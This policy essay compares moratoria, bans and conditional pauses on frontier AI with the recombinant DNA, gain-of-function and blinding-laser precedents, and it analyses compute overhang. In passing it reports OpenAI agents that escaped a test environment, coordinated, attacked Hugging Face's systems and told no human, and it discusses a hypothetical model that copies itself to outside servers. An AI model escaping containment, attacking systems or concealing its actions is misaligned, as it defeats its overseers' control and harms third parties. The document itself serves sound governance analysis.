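# Moratoria, Bans and Conditional Pauses for Frontier AI

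## What separates a moratorium, a ban and a conditional pause

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adopts an estimate that Chinese developers are about seven months behind.

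A company trains a new model by running a vast body of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Engineers measure the total computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Compute matters to anyone who wants to stop frontier AI because outsiders can see and count it more easily than any other ingredient. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the chips' single, narrow supply chain is also a significant source of leverage. Many proposals therefore rely on a compute threshold, a legal line set at a certain amount of training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine controls on chips, tracking of where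 they go and regulatory powers to block training runs above an agreed size.

A cap on compute draws only a rough line, because better algorithms and data also improve models. Finke therefore expects progress to continue under a cap, even one below the amounts of compute now in common use. For the same reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits on some AI research as well in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities.

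Stopping frontier AI became a practical question in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two strongest models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not finish restoring them until 1 July, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment. About 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, and 700 attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said the breach had forced it to pause model training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published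 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for a deliberate slowdown. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which may then do the same faster. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

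### Three instruments

A moratorium is a stop meant to be temporary, ending on a set date or by a later decision. A ban is a prohibition with no built-in end, and it lasts until someone repeals it or withdraws from it. A conditional pause is a promise or rule that work will continue until a named trigger is observed, such as a test result, and then stop until a named release condition is met. A speed limit, or pacing, slows development without stopping it, so it is none of the three. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training".

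Everyday usage ignores these distinctions. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Fortune (2023) called this a "6 month ban" in the link to its report, but the report quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng attacking it as a "6 month moratorium". Ng's term fits the definitions above, but in much of the argument that followed, people used the same word for quite different kinds of stop.

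### The 2023 dispute over "pause"

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, invited researchers, forecasters and activists to a written debate about an AI pause. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they "couldn't agree on basics of what they meant", the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in his review of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023). He sorted their positions into five groups.

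The open letter asked for a simple pause, a stop of about six months beginning at once. The organisers could find nobody to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander explained that companies would probably spend those months preparing their next big training run anyway while chips kept improving, so progress would arrive in one jump at the end. That jump comes from compute overhang, the stock of chips and methods that builds up during a stop. A surgical pause would start just before dangerous AI and last for almost the whole of the leader's lead. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for a little under two years. A regulatory pause would last until governments had set up an agency like the US drug regulator to review new models. Of the other two groups, one wanted a total stop and the other wanted no pause.

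The simple pause is a moratorium and the total stop is a ban. The surgical pause resembles a conditional pause, but a conditional pause needs an observable trigger named in advance, and "we are on the verge of dangerous AI" is a judgement somebody has to make at the time. Alexander conceded that we might not know when we have reached that point or how long the lead is. There is still a serious argument for waiting, because researchers learn more about making AI safe when they have strong models to experiment on. Amodei gave this as his reason for thinking that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 and a great deal in 2026.

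In the opening essay, *What's in a Pause?*, David Manheim (2023) tried to settle what the term meant before the debate began, because he saw little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that had no details. His own moratorium would leave existing systems in use and permit research on them. It would stop each dangerous type of model indefinitely, until safety experts within a standing international body agreed to relax the rules for that type, but it would not permanently ban all future AI. In the meantime, he wanted every country to immediately pass a law that would, from 2025, prohibit any model larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. The essay therefore combined a "moratorium" that had a release condition but no end date with a "full ban" that had a start date and exceptions for approved models. Manheim dismissed the six-month voluntary stop, which most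 of the public understood by "pause", as a distraction.

Rob Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) argued for a long pause, lasting decades if necessary. Manheim replied below the post that if this meant an indefinite moratorium on larger models, the two of them agreed. In a later passage that Alexander quotes, Manheim said his biggest surprise was how misleading the vocabulary had been, because many opponents had been arguing against something supporters weren't proposing. He also came to think that most of the remaining disagreement was about predictions, chiefly whether AI would be safe by default, and much less about values. That seems right, and it is a reason to set out a design clause by clause before arguing over it.

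### Seven questions for any design

A moratorium, ban or conditional pause can stop training, research, release or use. The June order against Anthropic stopped use but not training. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which targets buildings.

A halt can begin or end on a set date, by a decision, or because of a finding about the world. Lawmakers have given much less thought to how halts end than to how they begin. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop something, and none gives a full account of when operation may resume. Finke read eight treaties on arms and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement; they mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. He distinguishes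 a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit by a step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. This distinction is useful because a compute threshold can rise in stages.

Moratoria, bans and conditional pauses differ most in what happens if nobody makes a further decision. Treaty law can make this default very hard to change. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot simply leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

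The burden of proof usually falls on whoever opposes the default. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose opposed a pause and placed the burden on advocates of a moratorium, while Manheim would have allowed systems once their makers had reasonably shown that the risk was low.

One distinction is who decides. Perez also asks whose knowledge counts. In June the government made the decision without publishing a specific security finding. Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

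These measures also differ in whom they bind. Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, where one developer slows down or drops out of the race, from collective restraint, where several do so together. A company can stop without anyone's consent, but unless it is willing to fall behind, it gains only as much time as its lead allows.

### One limit written three ways

Suppose two countries, North and South, build all the frontier AI in the world. They agree on a compute threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP, an invented figure a little above the largest training run either has finished, and their agreement binds every developer in both countries. The negotiators have three drafts, each of which would take effect on 1 January.

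| | Six-month moratorium | Ban | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the stop | 1 January | 1 January | A test finds that a model can copy itself to outside servers without help |
| What ends it | 30 June | Joint repeal, or one side's withdrawal on four months' notice | A joint panel finds that safeguards reliably block the copying |
| If nobody decides | Large runs resume on 1 July | The stop continues | Runs continue before the trigger; the stop continues after it |
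| Who must prove what | Whoever wants an extension makes the case | Whoever wants to train makes the case | Testers show the danger; developers then show the safeguard |
| Who decides | Both governments | Both governments | The testers, then the panel |

In this example, a company in South secretly starts a run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP across several undeclared data centres on 1 March. In April a company in North tests its newest model, which it finished before January, for the ability to copy itself. The model succeeds in two of twenty attempts, both times after a tester supplied a missing password, and the test protocol does not specify whether supplying a password counts as help. On 31 May North's analysts notice electricity use in South that a large training run would explain, though there might be other explanations.

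Under the moratorium, North learns of the probable breach with a month left. Its easiest response is to wait, which leaves South with a four-month head start. The April test has no immediate effect because large runs have already stopped. In June, North wants an extension and has to use the test's two doubtful successes out of twenty to persuade South, which gains by refusing. The moratorium lapses. Finke expects developers who are confident that a time limit will lapse to use the waiting time to prepare, so on 1 July both sides start bigger runs than they could have managed in January.

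The ban has no end date. If North gives notice on 1 June, it is free on 1 October, by which time South's head start will have grown to seven months. Proof of a serious breach might let North suspend the treaty sooner, but North has only electricity figures. Finke recommended the four-month notice period, basing it on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider who was just starting to build. When a member already has the chips and has begun to train, the same clause delays the other members while that member's lead grows. The ban handles the April test better than the other two drafts because nobody needs to interpret the result, but this also means that a clean result would change nothing.

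Under a conditional pause, cheating takes a different form. South's training run on 1 March is lawful, so South has no reason to hide it. South cheats if its own tests show the new model copying itself and it doesn't report the result. Electricity figures can't reveal this, so an inspector would need to sit in on the tests. North, meanwhile, has to decide whether two successes in twenty attempts, with a password supplied, count as a trigger. Read strictly, they don't, and training continues. Some companies' safety policies call for a pause in cases of doubt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a clause in which Meta undertakes to "pause development while we investigate" whether a worrying result could lead to real catastrophe. If the draft included that clause, North would stop in April and South would not, which would put the more careful tester at a disadvantage.

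Scher and colleagues would object that the third draft's limits apply too late. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so limits must apply before anyone trains the dangerous system. In the example, the self-copying model already exists by the time a test finds it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well a company can contain a model it has just discovered is dangerous, and the escape of OpenAI's agents is a reason for concern.

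### Where the labels mislead

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that by "pause" she meant an indefinite global one on anything more advanced than existing AI. Her profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter (*Holly Elmore*), describes the aim as a treaty that lasts until representative oversight exists and development can proceed safely. Scher and colleagues likewise want a halt "until AI development can proceed without these risks". Both proposals are bans with a release condition. A conditional pause is hard to tell apart from either once its trigger has fired, because large runs have stopped, no date is set for restarting them, and developers must show that they can go on safely. The two camps disagree on a factual question, whether the danger sign has already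 appeared. Someone who thinks the events of July 2026 were that sign could support either kind of proposal.

A moratorium can also become permanent in practice. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary stops that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and worried that an AI pause might do the same. A moratorium still differs from a ban because someone must act to renew it, but renewal becomes a formality once it is no longer in doubt.

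Loose naming hides these differences. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, has a topic page called *AI moratorium* that defines its subject as "a temporary or permanent pause" on AI capabilities research. One entry on the page refers to a "Superintelligence Moratorium Letter", but the signatories of that 2025 statement asked for a prohibition on AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Another entry is a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI.

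Finke's proposal is harder to classify. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation drafted the conditions for loosening the compute limit. If the parties could not accept the draft by then, they could agree to extend for two more years or let the agreement end. Because the agreement would end by default, it is a moratorium. Changing only that clause, so that the agreement continued until the parties voted to end it, would make it a ban.

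## Temporary moratoria in biology and AI

The best-known moratorium in science lasted about seven months. In July 1974, eleven biologists working in the United States, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Scientists had recently learned to put recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied.

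### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1980

The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974) attributed the danger to the usual host, *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. New DNA put into *E. coli* might therefore spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects.

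The signers asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was making new plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, that might give a strain antibiotic resistance or a toxin it did not already have. Type 2 was joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The signers asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, a much wider class of work. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

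The deferral would last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. Accepting either condition mattered a great deal, because finding ways to contain the molecules turned out to be much quicker than evaluating the hazards.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers. As Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the participants had to decide whether the pause should end and, if so, how to do the work with the least risk. They agreed that most of it should proceed behind barriers as strong as the estimated risk required. They described four levels:

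- **Minimal risk:** laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, and prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk:** in addition, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for procedures that throw off fine droplets.
- **Moderate risk:** gloves, laboratories at negative air pressure, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
- **High risk:** air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, and rigorously tested bacteria.

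Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the lowest level of containment. Cloning random pieces of DNA from birds or mammals needed moderate containment, because the DNA might carry viruses that could infect people. The participants kept some experiments on hold, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

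Research could resume because participants realised that they could build bacteria and plasmids barely able to survive outside a laboratory, which they expected to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". The new strains were not ready, so in practice the riskier permitted experiments stayed on hold until somebody had built and tested them. Meanwhile, the basic hazard remained unmeasured. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the wild, and gave this as their reason for starting with strict rules and revising them later.

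In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines for the research it funded. It graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and the weakened bacteria from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required evidence that the cloned DNA would persist outside the laboratory in no more than one in 100 million bacteria. NIH also prohibited six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment.

Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not readily become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then cloned the DNA of a mouse tumour virus in bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, within three years of issuing them, and again in early 1980, after which most work with the standard strain needed only the lowest level of containment. Scientists did not run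 the hazard experiments that Berg's committee had asked for until after the moratorium had ended.

### Breaches, and why the moratorium held

Many scientists protested against the 1974 letter, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The known breaches were of the guidelines that replaced it. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. *Science* exposed the episode that September, and senators held a hearing on it in November. NIH dealt more harshly with Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, withdrawing some of his grants after he treated two patients abroad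 with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval.

Several things made the moratorium easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and even fewer supplied the materials. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had been writing to request plasmids for the same tumour virus experiment that Berg had voluntarily given up two years earlier. The people who received these requests knew what others were planning. The signers, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, were asking others to join them in stopping. Most of the field depended on a handful of public funders who were already writing rules. A British working party had reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar.

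Scientists also gave up little by complying. The two deferred types of experiment were a small part of molecular biology, the meeting was only months away, and the technique had no profitable application yet. Because all these conditions were present together, we cannot tell from this case which of them was essential. But the moratorium did end with a table matching experiments to containment, which gave scientists a reason to wait.

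### What Asilomar left out

Critics have objected more to who wrote the containment rules than to the rules themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The conference statement supports the critics on scope. Participants considered how to do the research with minimal danger to laboratory workers, the public and other species, but not whether some of it was worth doing or who should profit from it. They also put off the problems of large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture.

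The organisers defend the narrow agenda by saying that 150 people could not have settled a broader one in a few days. That is probably true, but the excluded questions came back quickly. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier grades of recombinant DNA work for several months while a panel of residents studied it. In early 1977 the panel let the work go ahead, with somewhat stricter conditions than NIH's. Lay people could evidently reach a decision on a technical subject within a few months.

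### Bird flu and other risky viruses

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for humans. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this work. The US government later imposed two broader pauses.

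| | H5N1 halt | Funding pause | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 20 January 2012 | 17 October 2014 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who acted | The researchers themselves | The White House | The President |
| What stopped | Work on making H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | New federal money for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals through the airways | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes pathogens more harmful |
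| Planned end | After 60 days | When a new policy was ready | When a new policy was ready, due within 120 days |
| Ended | 23 January 2013 | 19 December 2017 | No new policy by the deadline |
| What followed | Special US review before funding H5N1 work of this kind | Department-level review of each proposal likely to create a dangerous new pathogen | |

Like the DNA researchers, the flu researchers had the advantages of being few, knowing one another, and relying on a small group of funders. Even so, their 60-day pause lasted a year, because they were waiting for governments to settle the rules for the research. In January 2013 they ended the pause only for countries that had done so, and researchers with US funding had to wait until the US government published its criteria the next month.

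The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories, including one in which staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax. It worked through grants, so it did not bind privately funded scientists, although the White House asked them to stop voluntarily. NIH let some of the affected projects resume as exceptions while an advisory board and a contractor studied risks and benefits. The process took over three years. Critics of the review system that replaced the pause complained that officials judged proposals in private, a complaint similar to Kennedy's in 1975.

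The 2025 order came one day before a tighter policy, drafted in 2024, was due to take effect. The 120 days ended in early September 2025 without a replacement policy. In both of the government's pauses, the body that halted the work was also supposed to write the policy that would let it resume, and delay hurt the officials much less than the scientists. The H5N1 halt and the 2014 pause both lasted longer than the Asilomar moratorium, but were much shorter than the commercial whaling moratorium, which has been in force since 1986.

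### The 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 resembled the Berg letter in form. Its signatories called for a halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4, which was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange the halt quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols.

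No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that it lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Taken literally, his statement meant that OpenAI, the company the letter affected most, was already doing roughly what the signatories wanted, but without promising anything or letting anybody check. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were responses to its own safety failures.

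The 2023 pause proposal lacked almost every condition that had helped Berg. His committee had stopped its own experiments, whereas few of the 2023 signatories were in charge of a large training run. One exception, Elon Musk, signed the letter in the same month that he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. A limit set at GPT-4 would have held back the leader and given its competitors six months to catch up, so each company had a reason to want its rivals to pause. The companies had different investors, and no funder could cut off all of them. They could also make money by defying the request, which the biologists could not have done in 1974.

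The signatories asked the laboratories to develop safety protocols, but they set no meeting for completing them and no standard for judging them. A six-month pause would have ended whether or not the protocols existed.

Leaders of the companies have since said they would support slowing down if others did too. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) cites a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. According to the same draft, Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such promises are easy to make while nobody else has agreed. They do suggest that the obstacle in 2023 was the lack of any assurance about rivals more than a disagreement about danger. A public letter cannot provide that assurance.

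### Sanders's call for a pause

The March 2026 draft bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The halt would last until Congress passed laws on federal review of AI products before release, on protecting jobs and sharing the industry's wealth, and on the effects of data centres on electricity bills, the climate and local communities. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium expressly.

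By September, Senator Sanders had turned from data centers to AI itself. In August he had asked Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to keep their companies' promises to stop. On 3 September, his *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He relied mainly on the July escape of OpenAI's agents, and pointed out that none of them had told a human.

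Three weeks later he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill. Its pause would last until a new federal regulator was "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Violators could face up to twenty years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Opponents of sweeping restrictions argued chiefly that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that leaders could do the same now. The bill would make such agreements a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would start without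 them.

*Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (The Rundown AI, 2026) noted at the start of the month that Sanders had not said how long the pause would last or what the criteria for restarting would be. Berg's moratorium was to end when scientists knew more about the hazard or could contain it. According to the later summary, Sanders and Casar's would end when an agency existed and had rules. An administration could meet that condition without anyone having learned to control the models, or prolong the pause for years by leaving the agency unstaffed.

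Sanders had quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the July incident, but Patel objected that pausing immediately would make an AI takeover more likely, according to *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). "Pause to do what?" he asked. He would support a pause to ensure that AIs about to start improving themselves were well monitored, had the right aims and could pass those aims on to their successors. He doubted a global pause partly because computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it.

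### The compute overhang objection

Patel's last point is the compute overhang argument, and it has four premises:

1. While training is stopped, chips and methods keep improving and piling up.
2. When the stop ends, developers can use the whole stock at once, so AI advances faster than it otherwise would have.
3. A fast advance is more dangerous than a slow one.
4. The stop will end before safety work has made up for the extra danger.

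If all four hold, a pause leaves the world worse off than steady progress would have. The 2023 post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes an overhang that makes pausing harmful overall from one that only makes it less useful than it looks. Debaters often miss this difference.

Nobody disputes that chips would get better during a pause. One reader of the post calculated that if each new generation is four times as good, three generations in a three-year pause would make a dollar buy 64 times as much computation. That assumption about price is generous, but computation would get cheaper. A reader of the blog AI Impacts suggested that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. A strict halt would weaken the incentive to buy chips, though companies would still want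 them to serve customers.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a laboratory that needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Its compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling its research compute doubles its research speed. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the very beginning, it restarts with four times the compute and works twice as fast as it would have then. By Gan's equations, it finishes at about month 23, five months later than it would have without the pause.

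However, the laboratory need not use its new chips to go faster. Gan also shows that after waiting a year, the laboratory could follow its original schedule exactly by giving capability research one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. A rule for the period after the pause could therefore recover the full twelve months. Enforcing it would require distinguishing safety research from capability research, which Gan accepts is hard.

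**The danger of speed.** Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly risk of having a model of a given ability in the world. Step hazard is the risk of moving on to a stronger one. Let F be capability, running from 0 to 1, and t′(F) the time spent per unit of capability. If safety research achieves nothing, the total hazard is

∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where h is the state hazard and k the step hazard, and both sums run from 0 to 1. Going faster shrinks the first term, because the world spends less time with each dangerous model, and leaves the second alone. So in this model an overhang can reduce risk. A year's pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the laboratory waits with a fairly harmless model. It then saves 0.201, because the laboratory hurries past the dangerous ones. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 70. That 75 per cent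 is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured it. If the pause starts after about month 13, it raises the risk, since the laboratory then waits with a much more dangerous model.

These results depend on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rose with the square of speed instead, a laboratory moving twice as fast would face four times the hazard each month for half as many months, doubling the total. This is the overhang worry in exact form, and Gan says his result for early pauses would no longer hold if the effect were strong enough. There is good reason to expect hazard to rise more than proportionally, because testing a model, repairing it and passing laws about it all take calendar time.

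The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research produced the idea of using weakened bacteria, which made the next experiments safer. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that AI researchers would have less to do during a pause than the biologists did. Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and much of their theory was of little use. The objection has weakened since 2023, which is why Amodei now favours a slowdown.

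A pause can be dangerous if it collapses. The Soviet Union broke the 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium with a large series of tests that it had prepared in advance. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, raises the same concern about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Plan A would hold back software progress from about 2030 while compute kept growing. Forethought calculates that total compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise makes recursive self-improvement about five times faster, so it would run 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or a single day in 2040.

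How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, speeding up the process would do little additional harm. If the risk were 10 per cent and compute shortages would have kept progress gradual, a failed deal could make things far worse.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, accepts much of this. He reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and he thinks that a badly run or premature slowdown can do net harm. But he still puts the chance of a great future at 50 per cent with a crude ten-year slowdown and 20 per cent with none. He takes the overhang seriously but still thinks a slowdown is worthwhile, though these figures are guesses.

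### Capping compute as well

The obvious remedy is to stop chips from accumulating. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raised the possibility of regulatory limits on how much AI compute manufacturers produce each year. Forethought's alternative to Plan A goes further and would ban new compute and new chip factories during the slowdown, while letting capabilities grow slowly through better software.

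Plan A's co-author prefers the reverse, because inspectors can see and guard data centres, whereas algorithms leak. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. To deal with the overhang, his plan would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could easily destroy the other's if the deal failed. Forethought doubts that either government would do so, because the losses would be certain and immediate and the country that cheated would already be ahead.

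Forethought has the better argument about which to try first. A government that freezes hardware can allow more chips later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route, but it will find it very hard to demolish what it has built if it starts by building.

A freeze on hardware would leave part of the overhang in place. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past advances in algorithms and counted those that researchers could have made under various limits on compute. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. New methods would therefore keep accumulating during a hardware freeze unless the pause also covered research.

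Sanders's September bill would stop the development of advanced AI but allow data centre construction to continue, which is the arrangement most likely to create an overhang. His March bill would stop construction but not training. Together they would come close to a pause with a hardware freeze, at least in the United States. The March bill would also bar exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, although it could not stop those countries from making their own chips.

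## Why some bans hold: blinding lasers and biological weapons

The biologists of 1974 had to keep their promise for seven months, but states must keep a ban through changes of government, new technology and war, often without inspectors, as with the two weapons bans in this section. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed on the first day, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people, and nobody has yet proved a violation.

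### The laser ban, article by article

The ban on blinding lasers is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that its members extend by adding protocols on particular weapons. The CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) has four short articles.

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban covers the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, and it applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Members may not transfer these weapons to anyone, but they may still develop, make and store them. The phrase "specifically designed" came from US policy. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the talks, recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that the French delegation understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively",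 which would have excused any weapon with a second function. The Red Cross pressed the negotiators to spell out the broader meaning.

Armies also use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and these can blind people too. Article 2 therefore requires members to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training. Britain and the United States wanted this duty to fall on states because they feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone would face war crimes charges.

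Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of a legitimate military laser, including one used against optical equipment. This exemption is hard to apply to binoculars, because a laser doesn't damage the lenses, which concentrate the beam on the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it. She is probably right about Article 3, but Article 1 covers only weapons designed to blind the unaided eye, so a laser built only to injure people through binoculars may never have been illegal.

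Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200 using both eyes. A person at that limit must be 20 feet away to see what most people see from 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that acuity was the wrong measure because it captures blur, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates kept it because it was the only internationally recognised measure. A soldier blinded in one eye would not normally meet the definition.

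Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, and the chairman agreed that the checks would have to be intrusive. Austria proposed requiring members to consult each other about compliance problems, but the negotiators ran out of time for it. The protocol itself therefore provides for no inspections, reports or complaints.

### From science fiction to a treaty

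In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At one of them, experts compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

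The opportunity for a ban came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for a new protocol. Any government could block the protocol, since the conference would probably require consensus. The ICRC lobbied ministries and published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban and only the United States opposed having a ban at all.

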